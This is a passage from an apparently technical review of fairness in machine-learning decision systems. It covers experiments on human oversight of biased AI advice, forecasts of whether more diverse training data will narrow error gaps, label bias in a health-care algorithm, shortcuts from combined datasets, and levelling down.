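Crowd workers have little experience of hiring or lending, and their choices don't affect real applicants. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended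 on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

One group of professionals made these choices without help. A second got advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Both models' advice included a mark, calculated with LIME, for each of the applicant's characteristics, so participants could see a plus sign beside "male" and a minus sign beside "female".

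Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Participants without a model favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. Neither the warning nor the visible marks prevented the model's bias from affecting who got the job or the loan.

Participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the model rated that applicant well above the other. Most of them would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms rather than too trusting. Still, a modest influence on each choice was enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias.

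Participants' own preferences accounted for part of the rest. Before choosing, they had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, and Germans tended to prefer Germans while Italians preferred Italians. These preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as without one, and the fair model did not remove the bias by nationality. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

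All the professionals who used a model also saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations reduced or increased the model's influence. It does show that trained staff with a financial stake in the outcome can still pass on a model's discrimination when given both an explanation and an explicit warning.

### Adding the group disparity

A chart about one applicant cannot show a loan officer how often the model approves other people. Goyal and colleagues supplied some of this information in the second half of their experiment by telling all the participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. They also told some of the participants who saw applicants' colleges how strongly each college was associated with women. Everyone then judged another ten applicants.

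Among people who saw the college and had charts, the ratio of women's to men's approval rates rose significantly, with or without the details about each college. Among people without charts, the same information did not significantly change the ratio. This suggests that people need to know both that a disparity exists and which recommendations it might have affected. The researchers compared each person's decisions before and after the disclosure, so the fairness survey in between may also have had an effect.

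The gain was smaller than it sounds, because the charts had widened the disparity in the first place. People given both a chart and the extra information were more likely to recognise the unfairness than people given neither, but their decisions were not significantly more equal. Some participants remained unmoved, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

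A more recent experiment explained the model's bias to the people making the decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole to candidates based on the COMPAS data. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the model was against one ethnic group and how much each input contributed to the bias. The researchers report that, by most of their measures, decisions were significantly fairer with the charts than when participants decided alone.

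Much of this improvement can be explained more simply by the number of decisions each participant made, which differed across the three conditions. The researchers calculated the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction, and then averaged these gaps. Someone who judges four candidates of each race and gets one more right in one group than in the other has a gap of 25 points. The last column of the table gives the average gap for people who treat both races alike and are right 60% of the time, about as often as the participants were.

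| | Decisions per person | Reported racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| AI recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Chance alone would therefore produce a decline of about the same size. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation run before the study that the unequal numbers of decisions would not significantly affect the results, but their figures closely match what chance would produce. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether chance explains the decline.

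The study also gave participants no real bias to correct, because its simulated recommendations were right half the time for every group. The charts were generated with random numbers. They did not significantly reduce automation bias. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it. Someone who ignored the recommendations would have agreed with half of them, so there was little automation bias to reduce. The charts lowered the system's average usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

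### Why the results differ

A visible sign of gender narrowed the disparity in the experiment with professors and teachers but widened it in the one with loans, perhaps because the amount of other information differed. When the highlighted words were nearly all related to gender, they discredited the whole recommendation. In the loan charts, gender was one bar among several, and a participant who disapproved of using gender could still find other reasons to refuse a woman. One participant explained that the negatives "aside from gender" still pointed to late repayment. The rental listings, with 21 details each, offered even more reasons to agree with the model. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but an experiment could do so by varying how many other inputs appear beside the protected attribute.

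The definition of fairness matters too. Schoeffer and colleagues compared error rates, whereas the loan experiment compared approval rates in data where women repaid less often. A participant who tried only to be accurate would have looked unfair in the loan experiment, but not necessarily in Schoeffer and colleagues' study.

The effect of expertise is harder to determine. Professionals know more about the work, but they also have employers to please and firm opinions about applicants. The studies with crowd workers and with professionals used different tasks, so comparing their results would be a poor way to tell how the two groups differ.

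The experiments also had different results once the AI was removed. In the rental experiment, participants made ten more bids without help, and neither the model's bias nor the explanations had a detectable effect on them. In Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment, people who had seen recommendations without explanations shifted their later choices towards the gender the AI had favoured, while people who had also seen explanations shifted towards the other gender.

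Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked an unconscious resistance to the AI's preferences. This result is fragile because it rests on the 130 participants who had seen equally qualified pairs both before and after the advice, with 31 to 37 in each of four groups, and because the researchers had predicted that people would move towards the AI's bias. Even if it holds up, replacing a preference for men with a preference for women would not make the recruiters fair.

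### Reasons given to the person affected

Organisations can also explain a decision to the person it affects, and the law sometimes requires them to. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives two invented examples of refusals, each listing the three inputs that most influenced the decision. In the first, an employer tells a job applicant that she has less than three years' experience in technology, attended an all-female college and cannot program in Java. In the second, a bank tells a customer that their oldest account is ten years old and that they have four credit cards and no mortgage.

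Reasons like these give the recipient grounds for a challenge. If one of the four credit cards belongs to someone else, the customer can have the record corrected. The job applicant might show that she has used Java, or argue that experience in a related industry should count. Either could also try to meet the stated requirements and apply again.

The job applicant also has evidence of discrimination, because attending an all-female college obviously reveals gender. In the European Union, such an explanation might help her establish a presumption of discrimination, which the employer would then have to rebut. The customer's letter may also contain a proxy for gender. Women have historically owned less property than men, so a model that rewards having a mortgage can favour men. But the customer would need to know this history to suspect discrimination. Fahimi and colleagues add that the bank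 could defend the input as a legitimate sign of financial reliability, in which case the remedy would be to change who owns property rather than repair the model.

A short list also leaves things out. If a proxy has the fourth-largest influence, a letter with three reasons will not mention it.

Even a complete and honest explanation of one decision cannot reveal a disparity between groups, because a disparity is a difference between rates. Suppose the lender truthfully tells a refused applicant from group B that their income is too low, and sends the same letter to an applicant from group A with the same income. The letters would be identical whether the lender approved both groups at the same rate or one at three times the rate of the other. The applicants also cannot tell whether they would have repaid.

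Collecting the letters would help only a little. The lender refused 44% of group A's applicants and 56% of group B's, but a charity that somehow obtained all 720 refusal letters would find 440 to group A and 280 to group B, and might conclude that group A had the greater cause for complaint. To measure the disparity, the charity would also need to know how many people from each group had applied, and only the lender has that figure. The charity could still count how often each group's letters mention a postcode, which might point to a proxy worth investigating.

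## Estimating whether more diverse training data will help

Collecting data about under-represented groups is slow and expensive, and it does not always narrow the gap that prompted it. Developers can often use data they already have to forecast the benefit of collecting more, although some of these forecasts are unreliable.

### Splitting an error gap into parts

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide a gap in error rates into differences in variance, bias and noise. Variance and bias are defined across many models of the same type, each trained on a new random sample of the same size. Variance is the error caused by individual models departing from the majority prediction. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error caused by the majority prediction differing from the best prediction the inputs allow, usually because the model is too simple.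 Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because people with identical records can have different outcomes.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts which patients will need readmission, and is wrong about 17% of patients in group A and 32% in group B. An all-knowing statistician might divide the errors like this.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
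| Variance | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | More examples |
| Bias | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | A more flexible model |
| Noise | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.02 | New inputs |
| Total error | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 | |

More records from group B would remove at most 0.10 of the gap. Reducing the noise would require facts the hospital does not yet record, such as whether a patient has help at home. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalize their expected errors only by using new information or by predicting less well than it could for at least one group.

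A real developer does not have this table. Developers can estimate the variance by retraining on random subsets, but bias and noise depend on the best possible predictor, which is usually unknown, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also points out. Comparing two models on the same patients partly solves this problem. The noise is the same for both, so if a more flexible model narrows the gap by more than any change in variance can explain, the simpler model's bias was part of the cause. This comparison assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, so it cannot detect label bias.

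### Extending a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as its training set grows. To forecast the value of new data, a developer can draw one for each group:

1. Set aside test records, with enough people from every group to measure its error.
2. Train the model on random subsets of the remaining records, in several sizes, and repeat this many times for each size.
3. Average each group's error at each size.
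4. Fit a curve to the averages and extend it to larger sizes.

Chen and colleagues repeated the second step 50 times and fitted curves of the form

error = α/n^β + δ

where n is the number of training records. The first term shrinks as n grows, at a speed that depends on β. The floor, δ, consists of the noise and whatever bias remains however much data the developer buys.

For the hospital's group B, the error with n training records is 0.22 + 2/√n. Group A already has so many records that its error stays at 0.17. The gap between the groups is 0.15 with 400 records from group B, 0.10 with 1,600 and 0.075 with 6,400, and it never falls below 0.05. At $20 a record, the first 1,200 extra records cost $24,000 and cut the gap by 0.05, while the next 4,800 cost $96,000 and cut it by half as much.

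The floor is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose the hospital has only 400 records from group B, so it can measure errors only for training sets up to that size. A second curve, which falls more slowly towards a floor of 0.17, fits those measurements almost equally well.

| Records from group B | Error with a floor of 0.22 | Gap | Error with a floor of 0.17 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.420 | 0.250 | 0.420 | 0.250 |
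| 200 | 0.361 | 0.191 | 0.364 | 0.194 |
| 400 | 0.320 | 0.150 | 0.320 | 0.150 |
| 1,600 | 0.270 | 0.100 | 0.260 | 0.090 |
| 6,400 | 0.245 | 0.075 | 0.224 | 0.054 |
| Unlimited | 0.220 | 0.050 | 0.170 | 0 |

Up to 400 records, the two curves differ by about 0.002, far less than the hospital could detect. But one curve implies that data alone can close the gap, while the other implies that a third of it would remain however much data the hospital added. The curves give nearly the same predictions for the next 1,200 records, so the hospital could safely buy those, measure the gap again and then decide whether to buy more.

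Chen and colleagues tried the method on census data about 32,561 people, using a model that predicted who earned over $50,000. The model missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. The gap in miss rates between women and men fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. According to the fitted curves, this gap would level off at about 4 percentage points with unlimited data, and the gap in false positive rates would level off at about 8 points.

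To find out what else might help, they looked for groups in which the gap was unusually wide. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. One explanation is that "manager" covers jobs with very different salaries, and that the other inputs distinguish between these jobs better for men. If so, the developer should record the type of management job instead of adding more women to the training data.

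In another of their tests, a model used the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict deaths. A group's size was a poor guide to how accurate the model was for that group. Of the five ethnic groups, the model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for White patients.

### Ways to diversify the data

Collecting new records is the most direct way to learn more about a group, and usually the most expensive. It can also harm the people it is meant to help. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) warn in *Representation Matters* that targeted collection can subject a group to extra surveillance or bypass its consent. For instance, a hospital that wants more records from a small migrant community may have to ask about ethnicity or immigration, and patients may fear that the answers will reach the authorities. The hospital should explain why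 it is asking, let people refuse without affecting their care, and restrict access to the answers.

Removing names is not enough to protect privacy, especially in photographs. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) describes a public collection of skin photographs drawn from patients' medical records. Before its release, four dermatologists checked the photographs for full faces, recognizable tattoos and distinctive jewellery.

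Reweighting requires no new data. The developer multiplies each record's error during training by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. If group B makes up 30% of the hospital's patients but 10% of its training records, each of its records gets a weight of 3, and each record from group A gets a weight of 0.78. But group B's records still describe the same 400 people, whose individual quirks have more influence on the model. Larger weights can add more variance. A related method, group distributionally robust optimization, trains the model to reduce error for the group where it is highest.

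Resampling changes how often each record appears in training. Repeating records from group B has much the same effect as giving them more weight, including the risk that the model memorizes them. Discarding records from group A avoids that risk but loses information that could have helped with both groups.

Developers can also generate synthetic examples. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) did this with prompts such as "psoriasis on the leg of a dark-skinned woman". Such images are cheap and require no new patients, but the review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that image generators can under-represent darker skin or produce medically unreliable images. A generator trained on few examples of a disease on dark skin may draw it wrongly, and a model trained on those images will learn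 the mistake. Experts therefore need to check the images, and the developer must test the model on real patients. Synthetic text can also increase bias, as in the hate-speech experiments described earlier, where adding comments with the identity words swapped widened a racial gap.

### When a group's share matters

Rolf and colleagues made an early attempt to separate the effect of a group's share of the training data from the effect of having more data. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied its composition in five datasets, including skin images grouped by patients' age and book reviews grouped by genre. Overall error changed little across the middle range of group shares but could rise sharply when one group almost disappeared. In the skin data, this happened when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the training set. Error within individual groups often varied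 much more than overall error, so a developer could improve results for one group without raising the overall error much.

Reweighting and robust optimization helped most when a group's share of the training data was very small, and they helped less as that share grew. Reweighting made little difference on the census and online course data, and it made predictions of book ratings worse.

Even a developer who cares only about average error should usually over-represent small groups. Suppose each group's error has a removable part proportional to 1/nᵖ, with the same constant for every group. According to a formula derived by Rolf and colleagues, the best share of the data for a group that makes up a share γ of the population is then proportional to

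γ^(1/(p + 1))

If errors fall with the square root of n, p is 0.5 and the exponent is 2/3. For groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population, raising each share to the power 2/3 gives 0.93 and 0.22, so the smaller group should supply about 19% of the data. This is more than its share of the population because an extra record reduces error more in a group that has few.

The right share is much harder to find when the constants differ and the developer has to estimate them. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres. They fitted learning curves, chose the mix that should minimize the higher of the two genres' errors, and repeated this with ten pilot samples. On average, the recommended mix did better than equal shares or population shares. But for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost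 nothing to 82% across pilot samples.

More data can make a model worse. Of the 16,965 skin images in one training set, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Removing that study's images raised the model's AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

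Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for these uneven results in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on new data) and varied a group's share of that data from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model performed equally well on older patients whether or not its new data included any. But a skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had been fine-tuned without images from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on that group consistently predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share.

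The distance between groups inside the model was a better predictor. Alloula and colleagues compared the activations for two groups among cases with the same correct answer. They measured total variation distance, which is 0 if the two sets of activations have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If this distance is at most ε, then changing the mix of groups can change a group's accuracy by no more than

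2ε + the change in overall accuracy

For example, if ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 0.5 points, no group's accuracy can change by more than 4.5 points. The proof assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change the activations, but in experiments the distance also predicted the effect of balance when the researchers retrained the whole model.

They then applied the idea to two radiology models that other teams had trained on more than a million images each. Groups defined by the X-ray's view or the imaging procedure were furthest apart, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and gender. As predicted, balancing the data by view or procedure raised the average accuracy of the groups by two or three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

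If the distance is small, rebalancing will do little, but a hospital could still find a large gap between the groups. Small samples also make groups look further apart than they are, so the estimate is least reliable where developers need it most. The experiments reallocated a fixed number of records, so they do not show what happens when a developer adds new ones.

### Two diagnostic plots for diabetes and heart disease

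In *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025) propose two plots that cover both situations. They tested the plots on data from Lifelines, a study of 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands, using models that predict several years ahead who will develop diabetes or cardiovascular disease.

For the first plot, the researchers draw equal numbers of people from two groups, with the same rate of disease in each. They train models on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% of one group, keeping the total size fixed, and plot each group's AUC. A sloping line means representation matters. Two flat lines with a gap between them mean the models perform worse for one group for some other reason.

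In the heart-disease model, predictions for people over 50 improved until they made up about half the training data, and predictions for younger people got worse only when their share fell below about 40%. Performance differed by sex and by education but stayed about the same as each group's share changed, so there was no sign that adding women or men, or people with less education, would close those gaps. For diabetes, the results gave no clear reason to change the mix by age, sex or education. The AUC was about 0.96 for younger people and 0.94 for older people, whatever the mix.

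The second plot varies the amount of data from each group independently and keeps each group's natural rate of disease. For heart disease, adding records from one age group barely improved predictions for the other in a model built from decision trees. With logistic regression, a simpler model, adding younger people's records made predictions for older people worse, which is a reason to train a separate model for older people. For diabetes, more data from either age group improved predictions for both.

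Vethman and colleagues could not test ethnicity because non-Western migrants made up only 1.3% of the participants, compared with 3.2% of the region's population and nearly 15% of the country's. To learn whether more data from these migrants would help, researchers would first have to collect some, perhaps by working with studies in more diverse Dutch cities.

### Skin tone and skin disease

In one of the clearest cases of diverse data narrowing a performance gap, Daneshjou and colleagues collected 656 images from patients at Stanford clinics, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. They matched 207 images of dark skin with 208 of light skin by diagnosis, age and sex as closely as they could, and tested three existing cancer-detection models. All three performed worse on dark skin. DeepDerm, for example, detected 69% of cancers on light skin but only 23% on dark skin.

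The researchers could fine-tune two of the models on the new images. The table gives their AUC before and after.

| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Training DeepDerm with methods designed to protect the worst-served group, but without the new images, had not reduced its gap. This supports the view that the model lacked information about dark skin. But some of the improvement may have come from other differences between the new images and the old ones. The new images included uncommon diseases, and the HAM 10000 model had previously learned only from pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument.

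*DDI-CoCo* (2024) replicated the result and found another gap, between lesions that contrast strongly with the surrounding skin and those that do not. Fine-tuning on the diverse images also narrowed this gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, estimated that AUC was 0.07 lower on average for darker skin and attributed the difference to unbalanced training data.

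A newer study, *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), questions whether skin tone should be the first priority. A cancer model may fail on a dark-skinned patient with eczema because its training data included little dark skin or because it included no eczema. The researchers took a model trained on skin cancers and trained a simple classifier on its fixed internal features. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category, was 0.62 on familiar conditions and 0.21 on a collection of mostly other diseases. Across four models, the gap between skin tones on Daneshjou and colleagues' images was between 0.10 and 0.18, and the lightest-skinned group sometimes had the worst results.

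The drop for unfamiliar diseases is convincing, partly because the cancer model's features barely grouped images of the same disease together even before a classifier was applied. The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the researchers measured the gap as the difference between the best and worst of three groups, which is almost never zero. If a model's true balanced accuracy were 60% for every skin tone, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 percentage points. The study therefore cannot show whether the models have a real skin-tone gap, or how large it is.

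Its results suggest that a clinic with little money for labelling should start from a broadly trained model and label images of the diseases its own patients have. DermLIP, a model pre-trained on a broad range of dermatology data, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41 on the unfamiliar diseases with ten labelled images for each of seven categories, but only 0.36 with the full training set. The cancer model scored 0.19 with the same ten images per category. None of these scores is good enough for clinical use.

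## Biases that diverse data leave in place

A model trained on data that exactly match the population can still discriminate, because representative data don't correct a badly chosen label, undo past discrimination or stop the model from relying on a coincidental correlation.

### The wrong label in health care

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that helped US hospitals choose patients with complex health needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, without using race as an input. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

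Patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate how this affected who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

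The algorithm showed little racial bias in predicting cost, the label it was trained on. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so even accurate cost records understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors may all contribute to the difference in cost.

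Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have helped, because their records would have shown the same low spending. The model would only have predicted their lower costs more precisely. The bias was also present in a large dataset. When the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

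The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's data, using the same method but different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
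| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but found fewer of the most expensive patients. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers also tried a label that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess of 48,772 conditions by 84%, to 7,758, without any new patients or inputs. They measured the reduction in scores on existing data, not in the care patients received. The new label also has a weakness, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it.

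Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

### Accurate records of past discrimination

Sometimes the label is what the developer wants to predict and the records are correct, but earlier discrimination caused the outcomes. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples used to charge group B more interest, and the higher payments pushed some borrowers into default. A model trained on those defaults will rate group B as riskier, and records of another 10,000 borrowers on the same terms will only make the estimate more precise. The lender needs to know who would repay at the ordinary rate, which it could learn from group B customers who were charged that rate.

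Obermeyer and colleagues point to similar problems in credit scoring and hiring. Credit scores predict outcomes related to income, which reflect unequal pay and employment. Some hiring tools predict supervisors' ratings, which may be biased.

A representative dataset also preserves proxies. If postcode correlates with race in the population, it will correlate just as strongly in a perfect sample.

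### Which bias does most damage

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares these causes by damaging the training data in seven well-known datasets. Some tests removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. Others kept everyone but changed a share of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, for example by recording high earners as low earners. The test data stayed unchanged, so a group missing from training still counted in the results. The table gives the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for five of the paper's eight comparisons.

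| Data and groups | No change | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of labels changed | 80% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 52 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| Skin conditions, by skin tone | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| COMPAS, by race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

In the income data, changing a fifth of women's favourable labels widened the gap as much as leaving out every woman. Removing most of a group usually made little difference. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that research overstates how much under-representation contributes to discrimination.

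The strength of the proxies helps explain why label bias had such uneven effects. The researchers trained a second model to guess each person's group from the other inputs. Its AUC was 0.93 for sex in the income data and nearly 1 for sex in the X-rays, but only about 0.7 for race in the COMPAS data and for ethnicity in the employment data. The gap between groups grows more when a model can tell them apart, because the wrong labels then affect its predictions mainly for the disadvantaged group rather than for both. Removing the strongest proxies weakened the effect of the wrong labels on the gap.

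In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels changed, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of training altogether than when it was included. But most of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The clearest was for unmarried people in the income data, where leaving them out reduced the gap by 13 points.

The experiments are good evidence that a modest number of one-sided label errors can matter more than a severe shortage of records, but weaker evidence that shortages are harmless. If the same facts predict income for men and women, a model can learn to predict women's incomes from men's records. A model trained mostly on images of light skin may not learn to recognize a disease that looks different on dark skin. The test data also kept their original labels, so the experiments did not measure any bias already in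 those labels.

### Shortcuts from combined datasets

A hospital might diversify its data by adding another hospital's records. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with four large public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. They trained one model on images from one hospital and another on images from two, then tested both models on patients from both hospitals. They divided these patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons.

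The researchers blame a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that has no real connection with the outcome. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of one hospital's images and 1.3% of another's. A model trained on both can improve its average accuracy by recognising the hospital and predicting pneumonia less often at the second. Scanners and procedures leave traces in the images that make the hospital easy to recognise. A network could tell two of the collections from the other two with over 99% accuracy using a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. If the second hospital serves mostly minority patients, this shortcut will cause the model to miss pneumonia in the people the new data were supposed to help.

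In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for other patients, as this explanation predicts. Part of the loss may have a simpler cause, since adding images from a hospital where a disease is rarer can make a model less likely to diagnose it in any patient.

Compton and colleagues also discarded images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This balanced data gave better results than the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases, but better results than training on one hospital alone in only 33. Where adding images from the second hospital had already helped, balancing worsened results in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded useful images.

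### Balancing the wrong groups

An audit might find that a model works better for men than for women. Balancing the data by sex won't fix this if something other than sex imbalance causes the gap. In one case, balancing didn't help a chest X-ray model because it was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men's and women's images.

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) recreated this problem in four datasets of digits, X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers chose the training images so that guessing from whether the patient had a pacemaker gave the right answer for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test images, pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis.

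They trained 306 models, using four methods of reducing bias and up to 15 ways of dividing the data into groups. The table shows results for the two methods that change how much each group counts in training, averaged over the four datasets. "Sex" stands for the equivalent attribute in the other datasets, and "pacemaker" for the misleading feature.

| Groups used to reduce bias | Accuracy for the worse-served sex | Gap between the sexes |
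|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex, pacemaker and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Defining groups by pacemaker rather than sex helped most for the sex on which the model performed worse. The training data already had equal numbers of each sex, so after balancing by sex, the presence or absence of a pacemaker still matched the diagnosis in 87.5% of images. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis reduced this to 50%, so the model could no longer improve its predictions by relying on the pacemaker.

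The first two rows of the table differ by less than the variation between runs, but other results show that the wrong grouping can do harm. Across all four methods, grouping by sex or its equivalent lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments, in one case by 0.14 in AUC. Random groups also usually did worse than no intervention. Alloula and colleagues advise against reducing bias this way when nobody knows whether the available groups relate to its cause. They knew the cause in their experiments because they had planted it. A developer would have to find it, and may lack the records needed to group patients by it, such as who has a pacemaker.

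Groups can also be too broad. A hospital's data could match the population's share of Asian patients but include almost none from one community. Alloula and colleagues cite research that found the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four standard ethnic categories than between them. But using finer groups to adjust the training made no significant difference in the experiments, because those groups still did not account for the feature that caused the gap.

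### Levelling down

A disparity can also shrink because the better-served group does worse, which is known as levelling down. If the lender refused another 120 people in group A, that group's approval rate would fall to 44%, the same as group B's, and the impact ratio would rise to 1. Nobody in group B would gain a loan, and if the lender chose the 120 at random, about 103 of them would have repaid.

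*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a cancer-screening model that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developer first flags more borderline Black patients as high-risk, accepting some false alarms to find more cancers. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and benefits no Black patient.

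Most fairness measures require rates to be equal across groups but don't specify how high they should be. A developer who wants equal rates with the smallest loss of accuracy will change the model's least certain predictions in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a review of fairness methods for image recognition in which most methods reduced the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

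Results differ for models that use tabular data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that methods for reducing bias in these models tended to lower selection rates and true positive rates for the privileged group and raise them for the unprivileged group. Depending on the method, the unprivileged group's selection rate rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks. When the number of places is fixed, as it is for many jobs, selecting more people from one group means selecting fewer from another.

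Levelling down has also occurred in a widely used system. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to make the audience for each housing advert resemble the population eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, with Meta's correction switched on for one in each pair. The correction brought the racial mix within 10 percentage points of the researchers' estimate of the target in all 18 tests of race. But adverts with the correction reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget. In four of the six tests of a hair-product advert that the researchers examined more closely, both groups saw less of it with the correction on, whether the test compared Black and white users or women and men.

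The settlement counted how often users saw an advert rather than how many people saw it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an advert once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

To detect levelling down, an auditor must measure each group's rates, not just the gap between them, before and after the change, using records the developer did not train on. Mittelstadt and colleagues would also replace the requirement of equal rates with a minimum, such as finding at least 85% of cancers in every group. The developer would then have to improve results for the worse-served group and would have no reason to worsen them for the other.

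### Removing harmful examples

Instead of adding records, a developer can look for existing ones that make a model worse for a particular group. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a model and measure its average error, ℓ, for each group in a separate validation set.
2. Estimate how much each training record raises or lowers the model's confidence in the right answer for each group.
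3. Average these effects for each record, giving more weight to groups with larger errors.
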